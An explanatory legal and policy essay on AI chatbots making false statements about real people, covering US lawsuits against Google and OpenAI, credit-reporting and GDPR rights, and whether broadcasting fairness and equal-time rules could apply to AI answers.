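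Two people approached Starbuck in 2025. A woman asked whether it was true that "all those women" had accused him. Her mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes, and one member had pulled up a biography by Google's AI that mentioned assault allegations. Starbuck learned of the biography only because the woman was willing to ask him an embarrassing question. The other person, a stranger, told him he had read on Google AI that Starbuck took part in the riot, and believed it. The complaint doesn't name either person or give exact dates.

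He also alleges that his children and colleagues received false statements. He relies on a reply from Gemini, Bard's successor, stating that it had given false and defamatory information about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users".

That number is very weak evidence. A language model can invent a statistic as easily as it can invent a lawsuit, and it has no count of its past conversations unless the company connects it to usage records. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Google had done so. The figure also seems suspiciously high for the number of people who asked about one activist. Google's chief executive said in May 2025 that the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users, so 2.8 million would be about one in every 140 of them.

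### Why the allegations were enough

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received any of the 22 answers. But at the start of a lawsuit, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. The Delaware judge must also draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour.

Google also pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI's user count while accusing the same AI of constantly making things up. Adams replied that she could reject the count only by inferring that the AI's answers were never true, and she could not draw inferences in Google's favour at this stage. She thought it at least possible that the system tracked its users, counted them correctly, and gave the number without improper manipulation by Starbuck.

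Even if the count is right, it covers everyone who received any falsehood about Starbuck, and those falsehoods may not include the 22 statements in the lawsuit. To fill that gap, the judge also inferred that at least some of the 22 answers had gone to people in that group and not only to Starbuck, because somebody must have received them and millions of people had supposedly received something false. She held that the two people who approached him were enough by themselves to support publication of whatever they had read, and that he did not have to name them yet.

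The judge worried that Google's approach would make victims of mass publication describe how thousands or millions of readers came across a statement. She cited *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc.*, a 2024 Fourth Circuit appeals ruling about a tenant-screening report, for the rule that courts presume somebody has read an article in a circulating periodical. That presumption works for a newspaper because every copy contains the article. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because even if Gemini has hundreds of millions of users, the person who typed the question may be the only one who read about the shooting.

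Google relied heavily on Walters v. OpenAI, which OpenAI had won partly because the only reader did not believe ChatGPT's accusation. Adams did not follow that case, because Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, and because the Georgia judge had ruled on what a reasonable reader would think only after discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In Starbuck's case there was no such evidence of which warnings, if any, people saw when they asked about him. Google can use much of the same argument again once it can show what its warnings looked like.

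Starbuck will then need evidence from people who actually read the statements. The judge noted that showing receipt "may prove challenging", and Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two strangers would have to give their names and testify. "I do think that's probably our problem at that stage," she said. Their evidence would also have to match the statements in the lawsuit. If the mothers' group read the biography in June, that answer came before the lawyers' letters and the earliest of the 22 statements. Google's conversation logs could prove far more than the chatbot's estimate, if Google kept them and the court orders a search.

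As a public figure, Starbuck must also present clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the answers acted with actual malice. His evidence includes another reply from Gemini, which described its falsehoods about him as a deliberate bias that Google had engineered. Claims Journal (2026) notes that the judge put off the novel questions in the case. She did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

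### Keene v. Google

James Keene had better evidence of who read the false statements about him. He pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence in prison for the FBI against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir about the operation became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from Judge Thomas Durkin's ruling in Keene's case, which is in federal court in Chicago. Keene alleged that at least four AI Overviews made false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. In response to a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth", one overview stated that he was serving life without parole for multiple convictions. Another stated that the sentence was for murdering three women, and a third stated only that he had been convicted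 of drug trafficking. A search for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" produced an overview stating that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Google's system seems to have confused him with Hall. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

Keene complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June. He says Google apologised each time and called the statements errors by its AI. By then relatives, friends and acquaintances had seen at least two of the overviews.

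On 14 September 2026, Judge Durkin let the claim proceed on three of the four overviews. He excluded the one about drug trafficking, which was fairly close to Keene's guilty plea. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google had argued its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking an AI Overview as fact. But test searches by Keene's lawyer had shown no disclaimer, so the judge left the question of whether one was present for later.

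Durkin was also not persuaded by the argument that users could have checked the Wikipedia link. In his view, a citation makes a statement look like a summary of the source, which gives most people less reason to open it. In Pew's browsing data, people hardly ever clicked on a cited source, which supports his view.

His reason for setting Walters aside goes further than the one given in Delaware. The journalist in Walters chose to ask a chatbot for a piece of work and then received several signs that the result was false. Someone who types a man's name and "net worth" into Google is looking for a fact and may not be thinking about AI at all. If other courts accept that distinction, Walters will be little help to companies that put AI answers into ordinary search.

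Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that the claim about Butner appeared on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained to Google. In July an overview described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in late September others called him a former drug kingpin and said he had a weapons conviction. Keene says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. He lists people who saw the same or similar results. He must also prove actual malice, and he relies on Google's apologies to show that it knew. Google had not answered the new complaint by mid-October.

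The readers Keene can name probably did him the least harm. His relatives know he is not in prison for murder. A television producer who looked him up and decided not to call would matter far more to his career, but she has no reason to tell him.

### What counts as a correction

Unlike a newspaper article, the overviews about Keene had no master copy to correct. Even if Google had blocked the exact wording about a life sentence for three murders, its system could have written the next day that he would die in prison for killing three people.

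An English court faced a simpler version of this problem in 2009. In Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica, a company sued over extracts that Google's search engine had automatically assembled from web pages, some of which linked its courses with the word "scam". The judge held that Google was not a publisher, partly because it could not "merely press a button" to stop the words from reappearing. The Court of Appeal later held, in a case about blog hosting, that Google could become a publisher once it had received a complaint. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, doubt that courts would now follow the 2009 ruling. They argue that companies design and tune AI systems very carefully for profit, so it makes little sense to treat the output as beyond the companies' control.

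The Munich injunction leaves Google to work out how to keep the banned claims out of future overviews. Google said in response to the ruling that "the overwhelming majority" of its overviews were accurate, according to Security Management. Even if that is true, it does not help a publisher whose customers see an inaccurate one.

For an answer that varies, a correction can only lower the chance of an error. Suppose that 8% of answers about a man call him a murderer, and the provider brings this down to 0.1%. If 1,000 people ask about him each year, the number who read the accusation falls from 80 to about one. He is much better off, but the provider still can't promise that nobody will see it, and it may not even be able to tell that the error remains. If it asks the question 1,000 times as a test, the chance of seeing no error at all is

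(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 37%

A court could reasonably accept a low rate as compliance if it also required the provider to keep testing and to act quickly on new complaints. Keene's experience suggests that an apology without such testing is worth little.

None of this reaches the 80 people who have already read that the man is a murderer. A provider that stores conversations could contact them, and American law already requires companies that sell credit reports to do something similar.

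### How credit-reporting law opens private reports

A credit bureau, like a chatbot, gives information about absent people to one customer at a time. A landlord orders a report on an applicant, reads it alone and turns her down. If the report confuses her with somebody who went bankrupt, she can't find the mistake unless she can see the report. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to address this kind of secrecy, and the act also covers companies that sell background checks on tenants and job applicants.

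Under the act, a landlord who rejects someone because of a report must tell her so and name the company that supplied it. She can then ask the company for everything in her file and for the names of those who received a report about her in the past year, or in the past two years if it was for a job. If she disputes an entry, the company must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and delete anything that is wrong or cannot be verified. It must also send the correction to recent recipients if she asks.

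Even before anyone complains, the company must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. If it deliberately breaks the act, people can each claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss. In return, the act restricts defamation claims based on what these disclosures reveal, unless the company acted with malice or meant to cause harm.

*Fair Credit Reporting Act Update* (2025) describes two opinions that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the industry, published in January 2024 to explain what the duties mean in practice for background checks and credit files. The bureau withdrew both opinions in May 2025, but the duties in the act remain.

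General-purpose chatbots probably fall outside the act. The act applies to companies that regularly collect or evaluate information about people to supply reports on them, mainly for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT for that purpose, even if a landlord uses it that way. A company that sold an AI tool for screening tenants would find it much harder to argue that the act did not apply.

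The duty to tell a rejected applicant would be the easiest to extend. A legislature could require landlords and employers to tell applicants when an AI answer contributed to their rejection, and to keep a copy of the answer. This would give the victim the text and the name of a reader without placing any burden on the provider. The duty to show a person her file is harder to extend because a chatbot has no file on her. The nearest equivalent would be to search stored conversations for her name.

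### Proof of a reader in credit cases

Even with these rights, a victim may fail in an American federal court if she cannot show that somebody received a false report, because the Constitution allows federal courts to hear only claims about concrete harm. The Supreme Court applied that limit to credit reports in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011. The dealer ordered his credit report, which carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American companies may not do business with. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it instead. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained the same kind of alert.

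TransUnion's records showed that it had sent reports on 1,853 of them to possible lenders during the period in the lawsuit. For the rest, the alert had stayed in its files:

8,185 − 1,853 = 6,332

The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm from the inaccurate alerts. Justice Kavanaugh compared the other files to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. The dissenting justices thought that Congress had given all 8,185 people a right to accurate files, and that TransUnion had broken its duty to each of them.

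A model that would call a woman a fraudster if anyone asked is much like those 6,332 files. She might test the system, find the accusation in half its answers and still have no claim in federal court until the accusation reaches someone else. TransUnion knew which reports it had sent, so the two sides could agree on the number, but she would need the chatbot's provider to search its logs to find out whether anyone else had received the accusation.

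The Fernandez case raised the further question of whether sending a report is enough for its subject to sue if nobody reads it. RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, had given an apartment complex a report on Marco Fernandez with a misleading alert about the same government list. The trial judge thought that sending it was enough. But McGlinchey's *4th Circuit Holds Rental Applicant Lacks Standing to Bring FCRA Claims* explains that the complex's staff could not remember whether they had ever looked at the alert. The Fourth Circuit held in September 2024 that Fernandez could not sue without evidence that somebody had read and understood the alert, and it cancelled the trial judge's order allowing a class action.

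It should be easier to prove that someone read a chatbot's statement, because the user has asked a question and is normally waiting for the reply, whereas an alert can sit unnoticed in a long tenant report. AI Overviews fall in between, because Google shows them to people who may scroll past them to the links. Logs could show that an overview appeared on 10,000 screens, but not that anybody read the sentence at issue.

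### European rights over personal data

European data protection law applies whether or not anyone read the false statement. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides how to use information about identifiable people must keep it accurate. People can ask for a copy of what the company holds about them, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the information erased. Regulators can enforce these rights, so a victim does not have to pay for a lawsuit.

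The right to a copy includes information about who has received the data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that people are normally entitled to know the recipients' actual identities, not just a general description such as "advertisers". A company that corrects or erases data must also tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

In theory, a man whom a chatbot has called a murderer could ask the provider which users had read the claim and have the provider send them a correction. The provider would object that other people's conversations are private, and the GDPR does say that the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. The provider could address much of this concern by giving him the text of the answers and the number of readers, and by contacting the readers itself. Whether regulators would order a search of other users' chats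 is unsettled. They do punish refusals in more ordinary cases. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Norwegian Supervisory Authority fines company for failure to provide access to information* describes a January 2026 fine against Timegrip, which held records that employees of a bankrupt retail chain needed to document their working hours.

Binns and Edwards think data protection suits ordinary people better than libel does. Libel focuses on damages, but most victims mainly want the chatbot to stop repeating the accusation to strangers. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, suspects that a language model once made up a quotation from him. Somebody pointed him to a clickbait website that quoted him on whether an AI could replace an actor in the Harry Potter films. He had never spoken to the site, which also wrongly placed him at Cambridge.

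The first obstacle is a dispute over whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in 2024 that it does not, because a model stores only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. Binns and Edwards reply that encrypted text is also unreadable, yet it remains personal data for anyone who can decrypt it. A model also represents the name Müller differently depending on whether the surrounding words point to one footballer or another, so it can single out an individual. Binns and Edwards concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence, for whom the model may be extrapolating from other people with similar names. The European Data Protection Board took a position between the two in December 2024, saying that regulators must decide model by model. The dispute matters less for an answer that a provider has already stored,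 because that answer is readable text containing the person's name.

A provider that accepts the duty usually tries to meet it by filtering the person's name. After ChatGPT told people that Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, was dead, OpenAI apparently stopped it from responding to prompts that mentioned him. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete its models. Filters can miss a nickname or a description such as "the mayor's brother", and they can block answers about other people with the same name. Instructions to the model have similar weaknesses. A service that looks up web pages before replying may make fewer errors, but it can still summarise the pages wrongly.

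Developers can also change the model itself. Retraining it without the documents about a person is effective but expensive. Cheaper "unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of particular documents, but they also weaken the model's other abilities somewhat. Binns and Edwards cite an experiment in which most of that loss came with the first 800,000 documents removed. They estimate that a few hundred thousand requests could noticeably degrade a model, if removing a person is about as hard as removing a document. Google's search engine received around three million removal requests in the first five years of the EU's "right to be forgotten".

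Other researchers have corrected single facts inside a model by adjusting the numbers that encode them. In one example, they changed the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, and the change held even when they described the tower without naming it. Later work extended this to tens of thousands of facts. These methods date from 2024 or earlier, and they work best on something the model has learned. An invented accusation may have no source document to unlearn and no stable fact to edit. Removing what a model has learned about an obscure person could lead to more invented claims.

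Binns and Edwards therefore suggest judging each request by how serious the falsehood is and how much it would cost to fix. They also want AI companies to have a public duty to take reasonable care not to spread false information, because individual rights help only the people who use them.

### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), the reply stated that he had murdered two sons, aged seven and ten, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which makes it hard to argue that it was about another Holmen.

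As far as anyone knows, only Holmen read the answer. If so, he would have no defamation claim, and an American federal court would probably treat him like the 6,332 people whose alerts never left TransUnion's files. He told the BBC in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that he worries "someone could read this output and believe it is true". Data protection law lets him complain about that risk without finding anyone who read the answer and believed it.

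Holmen complained to Norway's data protection regulator on 20 March 2025 with the help of noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna. The group argues that OpenAI broke the GDPR's accuracy rule, and has asked the regulator to make the company delete the false output and adjust its model. Holmen also wants the company fined. ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the story by the time he complained, because it had begun to search the web when users asked about people. This protects him when strangers ask about him, but it is unclear whether the model would still invent the murders if it answered without searching.

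By the end of June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken over as lead authority in the case. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending.

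## Can broadcasting duties be carried over to private answers?

Defamation and data protection law deal with errors about particular people. Neither would help a politician if a chatbot described her accurately but always made her rival sound better. American radio and television stations have had legal duties that dealt with this kind of slant, some of which still apply.

### What stations had to do

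The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission to decide who could broadcast on which frequency. The commission had to license stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", but the act also forbade it to censor them. Samples and Matzko (2020) see a tension between these instructions in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, because a commission can hardly prefer one station's programmes to another's without judging what people say on them. The FCC replaced the commission in 1934. The other duties were enforceable because a station that ignored them could lose its licence.

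The equal opportunities rule for candidates, often called equal time, also dates from 1927 and is still law. If a station lets a candidate use its airtime, it must offer the candidate's opponents comparable time and placement. According to FCC (2026) guidance, the station must record any free time in its online political file as soon as possible so that opponents can ask for theirs, which they have one week to do. In 1959 Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events. The following year it had to suspend the rule so that Kennedy and Nixon could debate on television, according to the Free Speech Center's *Equal Time Rule*. The rule assumes that an opponent who gets a similar slot will reach a similar audience.

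In the Mayflower decision of 1941, the FCC considered a Boston station that had broadcast editorials in favour of political candidates. It renewed the station's licence because the editorials had stopped, and declared that a broadcaster could not be an advocate. Magarian's *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions* describes this short-lived ban as the first enforceable forerunner of the fairness doctrine.

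The fairness doctrine replaced the ban in 1949. Stations could now express opinions, but they had to give a reasonable share of their airtime to important public issues and a reasonable opportunity to opposing views. A station could broadcast one side on Monday and the other on Thursday, rather than balance each programme, on the assumption that much the same people would hear both.

The personal attack rule came closest to what Mark Walters needed when ChatGPT falsely accused him of a crime. If someone attacked a person's honesty, character or integrity on the air while discussing a controversial issue, the station had a week to send that person the date and time of the broadcast, a script, tape or summary of the attack, and an offer of time to reply. A related rule gave stations 24 hours to do the same for candidates whose opponents they had endorsed. These rules let people learn of broadcasts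 they had never heard, but they depended on the station knowing what it had aired.

Stations must also announce who paid for sponsored material, and they must keep public files of political advertising. Both duties remain in force.

### Scarce frequencies and free newspapers

In 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC sided with Cook, and in Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC (1969) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld both the personal attack rule and the fairness doctrine. The Court reasoned that because more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the government could require those who got one to share it. It also put listeners' interests ahead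 of the station's.

Five years later, the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. A Florida law gave any candidate criticised by a newspaper the right to a free reply of equal prominence. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space in the Miami Herald after it published editorials against him. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Court unanimously struck down the law in an opinion that did not mention Red Lion. It reasoned that the government could not tell editors what to print, and that a newspaper that had to print replies might criticise fewer people.

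A chatbot company is more like the Miami Herald than the radio station, because it doesn't need a frequency that the government must deny to somebody else. The Court struck down the law in Tornillo even though Tornillo's side argued that a few owners controlled the newspapers, so a similar argument about the handful of companies that provide most AI answers may not succeed. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Court said that a state cannot interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. That case concerned social networks, and the Court left open how it would treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A state might argue that a tailored answer is like such a feed, though companies train their models to follow detailed policies on political questions, which looks more like editing.

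The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, after a dispute over a Syracuse television station's advertisements for a nuclear power plant. It decided that the doctrine violated the First Amendment and did not serve the public interest. Magarian explains that a federal appeals court accepted the public-interest conclusion in 1989 without ruling on the First Amendment. The rules on personal attacks and political editorials lasted until 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to repeal them. The Supreme Court has never overruled Red Lion.

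### Why a private message is not a broadcast

The Communications Act defines broadcasting as sending out radio communications "intended to be received by the public". A chatbot's reply may travel by radio between a mast and a user's phone, but it falls outside this definition because the company intends it for the person who asked. A mobile phone call falls outside it for the same reason.

Even a large audience may not be enough to make a service count as broadcasting. In 1987 the FCC decided that subscription television was not broadcasting, because the companies scrambled their signals so that only paying customers could watch. A federal appeals court upheld the decision the following year. Thousands of subscribers could be watching the same film at once, so an AI reply composed for one person is even harder to classify as broadcasting.

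The FCC guidance also states that the equal opportunities rules do not apply to cable channels or other forms of distribution. Congress could rewrite the definition to include answer services, but courts could still strike down the new law under the reasoning in Tornillo.

### Selective enforcement and silence

The main practical criticism of these duties is that officials used them against their opponents. Samples and Matzko, who wrote the essay at the libertarian Cato Institute, describe the case of Bob Shuler, a Methodist minister with a Los Angeles radio station and about 600,000 regular listeners. His broadcasts about a fraud scandal helped force out the city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, and the district attorney, who was later convicted of bribery. The mayor decided not to run again.

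When Shuler's licence came up for renewal in 1930, Nix served as the complainant's lawyer and questioned the witnesses. The examiner recommended renewal anyway, partly because Shuler's own broadcasts took up only three of the station's 23 hours a week. The commission overruled him, and an appeals court upheld its decision. Among Shuler's offences was causing "political distrust and civic discord". In 1931 the Supreme Court held that Minnesota could not shut down a newspaper for its attacks on officials, so Shuler would probably have kept his platform if it had been a newspaper instead of a radio station.

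Shuler lost his station under the general public-interest standard, years before the fairness doctrine existed, but officials later used the doctrine in a similar way. The journalist Fred Friendly reported in the 1970s that Democrats had organised complaints against right-wing stations in the early 1960s, hoping the cost of airing free replies would make the stations drop their commentators. Cook, who won in Red Lion, had worked with the Democratic National Committee.

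Under the fairness doctrine, a station could avoid complaints by avoiding controversy. It was supposed to cover important issues, but the FCC rarely enforced this requirement, so silence was usually safer than a one-sided programme. Political talk radio grew rapidly after the FCC abolished the doctrine in 1987, as one would expect if the doctrine had been holding it back. But the timing doesn't prove this, because AM stations were also losing their music listeners to FM and needed something else to broadcast.

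Defenders reply that companies can suppress opinions too. The law professor Jerome Barron argued that owners and advertisers tend to avoid unfamiliar ideas, and that the person making a fairness complaint represented the public, not the state. He also accepted that the FCC enforced the doctrine clumsily. Magarian finds some truth on both sides and suggests a revived doctrine for conventional mass media, with safeguards against political manipulation. Goodman (2008), in *No time for equal time*, opposed any revival.

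Barron's concern applies to chatbots, since a company can change how its model discusses abortion without telling anyone. But the safeguards would have to be very good, because people could not easily tell whether a regulator of private answers was treating two companies alike. A broadcasting regulator at least had to justify its decisions about programmes the public had heard.

### The Colbert interview

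The equal opportunities rule became a political issue again in 2026. The FCC had decided in 2006 that interviews on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno* counted as news and were therefore exempt from the rule. In January 2026 it warned stations not to assume that this decision covered similar shows. It said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show qualified for the exemption, and it added that a programme with partisan motives would not qualify.

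Critics of the shows had some evidence of imbalance. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cites a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, which found that late-night programmes had hosted 31 Democrats and no elected Republicans. In *Brendan Carr Has a Point About the Equal Time Rule*, Columbus (2026) thinks the FCC's chairman is partly right about the law, but compares him to a stopped clock.

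On 16 February Stephen Colbert told viewers of *The Late Show* on CBS that the network's lawyers had stopped him from broadcasting an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. Early voting in the primary began the next day. CBS said it had only advised him that the interview could trigger the equal-time rule, according to *After Colbert says CBS blocked interview, FCC commissioner weighs in* (Nawaz, Cuevas and Magpayo). *Colbert, Talarico and the FCC* (Paulson, 2026) places the truth somewhere between the two accounts. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, denied any government censorship and accused Talarico of using the incident to raise money, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC's Carr Calls Colbert-Talarico Controversy a 'Hoax'* (2026).

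The show put the 15-minute interview on YouTube, where the rule does not apply, and it drew more than 8 million views, according to JURIST's *US dispatch* (2026). In a primary, the rule entitles only candidates for the same party's nomination to airtime. Broadcasting the interview would therefore have mainly benefited Jasmine Crockett, another Democrat, and would not have entitled any Republican to airtime.

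In May ABC asked the FCC to confirm that its daytime talk show *The View* was exempt. The FCC notice on that request points out that the rule does not prohibit anyone from interviewing a candidate. That is true, but an interview can be expensive. If six people are running, a 15-minute interview with one of them could oblige the station to offer the others

5 × 15 = 75 minutes

Under the equal-time rule, a producer who cannot spare 75 minutes will probably cancel the interview. In *It's time to retire the Equal-Time Rules*, Lyons argues that Congress should repeal the rule rather than rely on the FCC to stretch the exemption for news.

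Carr's critics also object to whom the FCC chose to warn. Its notice addressed only television, although the law firm Wiley, in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), thought the same reasoning would cover radio. Terry and Ugland criticise the uneven treatment of late-night television and talk radio in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (2026). They also note that the FCC began investigating *The View* after Carr publicly accused the show of breaking the law.

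On 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the FCC from reviewing ABC's station licences early. She found that the review was retaliation for coverage and jokes that President Trump disliked, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). Carr had said the review concerned racial discrimination in Disney's diversity programmes. ABC's lawyers told the court that, because of the pressure, *The View* had already stopped inviting candidates and another Talarico interview, with Jimmy Kimmel, had gone to YouTube. These examples come from a litigant, and the ruling is preliminary and concerns licences, not equal time. But they fit the older complaint that a broadcaster who fears for its licence will hold back more than the rules require.

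### Each duty applied to a private answer

The table sets out what each broadcasting duty would need if a legislature tried to apply it to an answer service.

| Duty | What triggers it | Who detects a breach | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest licence | An application or renewal | The regulator, competitors and listeners | A licence for large answer services, with tests of their answers at renewal |
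| Equal opportunities | A candidate appears outside exempt news programmes | Opponents who watch the station or read its political file | If one candidate can supply material to the service, the same offer to the others |
| Ban on editorials (1941–1949) | The station supports a cause or candidate | Anyone listening | A ban on recommending candidates |
| Fairness doctrine (1949–1987) | The station covers a controversial issue | Regular listeners | Opposing views in the same answer |
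| Personal attack rule (until 2000) | A speaker attacks someone's character while discussing a controversial issue | The station, the person attacked and other listeners | A notice to the person, or a right to ask what the service says about her |
| Sponsorship disclosure | Somebody pays for material | Investigators who can see payment records | A label inside the answer |
| Political file | A candidate gets free time, or somebody buys political advertising | Opponents and journalists | A public archive of political advertisements and of the service's instructions about elections |

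Sponsorship disclosure would be the easiest duty to carry over, because enforcing it never depended on a shared audience noticing violations. A listener in the 1950s could not tell from hearing a song that a record company had paid the disc jockey to play it. Congressional investigators discovered the practice by tracing payments, and they could do the same with a company that took payment to recommend a mortgage or a candidate. A disclosure label also works when only one person reads it.

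A ban on recommending candidates would be fairly easy to test, since a tester can spot an open endorsement in a single answer. The ban would miss the more common problem of answers that endorse nobody but mention only one candidate's achievements.

The personal attack rule offers the most to people like Walters but would be very hard to apply. A station's staff knew which programmes they had broadcast, whereas an answer service would have to search every conversation for accusations and work out which John Miller each one was about. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 criticises the character of an identifiable living person. Every billion answers would then require

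1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000,000 notices

Many of those notices would be harmful. If a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband's behaviour is abusive and it answers yes, the company should not notify the husband, because he might guess who had asked even if the notice left out her name. It would be safer to give people a right to ask what the service tends to say about them, since the company could answer from fresh tests without searching anyone's conversations. But this right would help only people who already had some reason to ask.

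### A candidate who suspects a slant

Suppose a woman is running for a state senate seat. A volunteer tells her that a voter asked a chatbot which candidate would be better for local schools, and that it recommended her rival. She has no copy of the answer. When she asks the same question on her own phone, she gets a balanced comparison.

The equal opportunities rule would not help the candidate even if the chatbot were a television station, because her rival did not appear on it. The chatbot talked about him, as a newsreader might, and a newsreader's praise would not trigger the rule. The old rule on political editorials fits better. It would have required a station that endorsed her rival to send her the script within 24 hours and offer her time to reply.

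The fairness doctrine would give the candidate a remedy only if the service were one-sided overall, and it might not be. Suppose 1,000 voters ask a chatbot about the race. It gives the 500 whose earlier conversations suggest they lean left an answer that favours her, and the 500 who seem to lean right an answer that favours her rival. The answers are balanced overall, but no voter has read a balanced comparison. A station could balance its coverage over a week because its listeners might hear programmes favouring each side. Voters who ask a chatbot see only their own answers, so the service would have to include both sides in the same answer, or at least the same conversation.

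A balanced answer can still favour one candidate. If her rival has voted for three increases in school funding as a state senator and she has never sat in the legislature, an accurate answer to "Who has done more for schools?" may favour him. She would have a better complaint if the chatbot listed his votes but left out her eight years on the school board, especially if it mentioned similar experience for candidates of his party.

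Time to reply would also be worth less to her than it was to Cook. Suppose that 30,000 voters read slanted answers before the company admitted the problem, and that it then agreed to attach her reply to the next 30,000 answers about the race. If one in ten of the original readers asked again, her reply would reach at most

30,000 × 1/10 = 3,000

of the people who had read the slanted version. The company could write to all 30,000 if it had stored their conversations, but many people would object to receiving a candidate's message because of something they had asked in private.

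She would probably gain more from seeing the company's instructions to its model about elections and the results of its own tests for political bias. Those would not prove what the voter read, but she might be able to tell from them whether the recommendation followed the company's policy.

### Neutrality rules for models the government buys

Chatbots don't need a broadcasting licence under US law, so the federal government cannot threaten to withdraw one. But it buys a great deal of AI and can set conditions on those purchases. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be neutral and nonpartisan, and to be truthful when users ask for facts, which includes acknowledging uncertainty.

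In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the White House budget director, tells agencies how to apply the order. He quotes the neutrality principle, under which developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception makes the principle work partly like sponsorship disclosure, since a company can comply by showing its instructions to the user.

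Agencies check compliance mainly through documents. A vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for them to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the instructions the model receives on contested questions and the results of bias tests, such as tests that compare answers to matching prompts about opposing political positions. It may ask about changes made to satisfy a foreign government, which would include changes made to meet China's requirement that generative AI uphold "core socialist values". If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

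In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors test their own systems and also receive the complaints. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, and most large developers already had contracts. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, adds that the government kept expanding its use of Grok after she and others had complained about its answers on the Holocaust and a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Vought partly answers the criticism by requiring agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations. But if one company lost a contract over bias while Grok's continued, competitors could reasonably suspect the kind of selective enforcement that broadcasters complained about.

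The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, proposed stronger checks. Its June 2026 draft would let the government test a model at any time without warning, and keep its questions and methods secret unless it penalised the contractor for bias, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The draft would also require contractors to ensure neutrality, whereas an earlier version had asked for "commercial efforts" towards it.

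A company cannot train its model to pass secret test questions it has never seen, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials are applying the same standard to every company. Baker Botts noted in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the clause's first draft offered no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had objections in August (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued its policy on 1 October after accepting some of the public's comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and the policy took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

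The June draft also gave the government ownership of the questions its employees ask and the answers they receive. An agency with those records could check what a model had told its staff, as well as how the model performed in a test. The candidate for the state senate has no access to her voters' conversations, and the order does not cover the chatbot on their phones. The order could still affect what they read if a developer uses the same adjusted model for both the government and the public.

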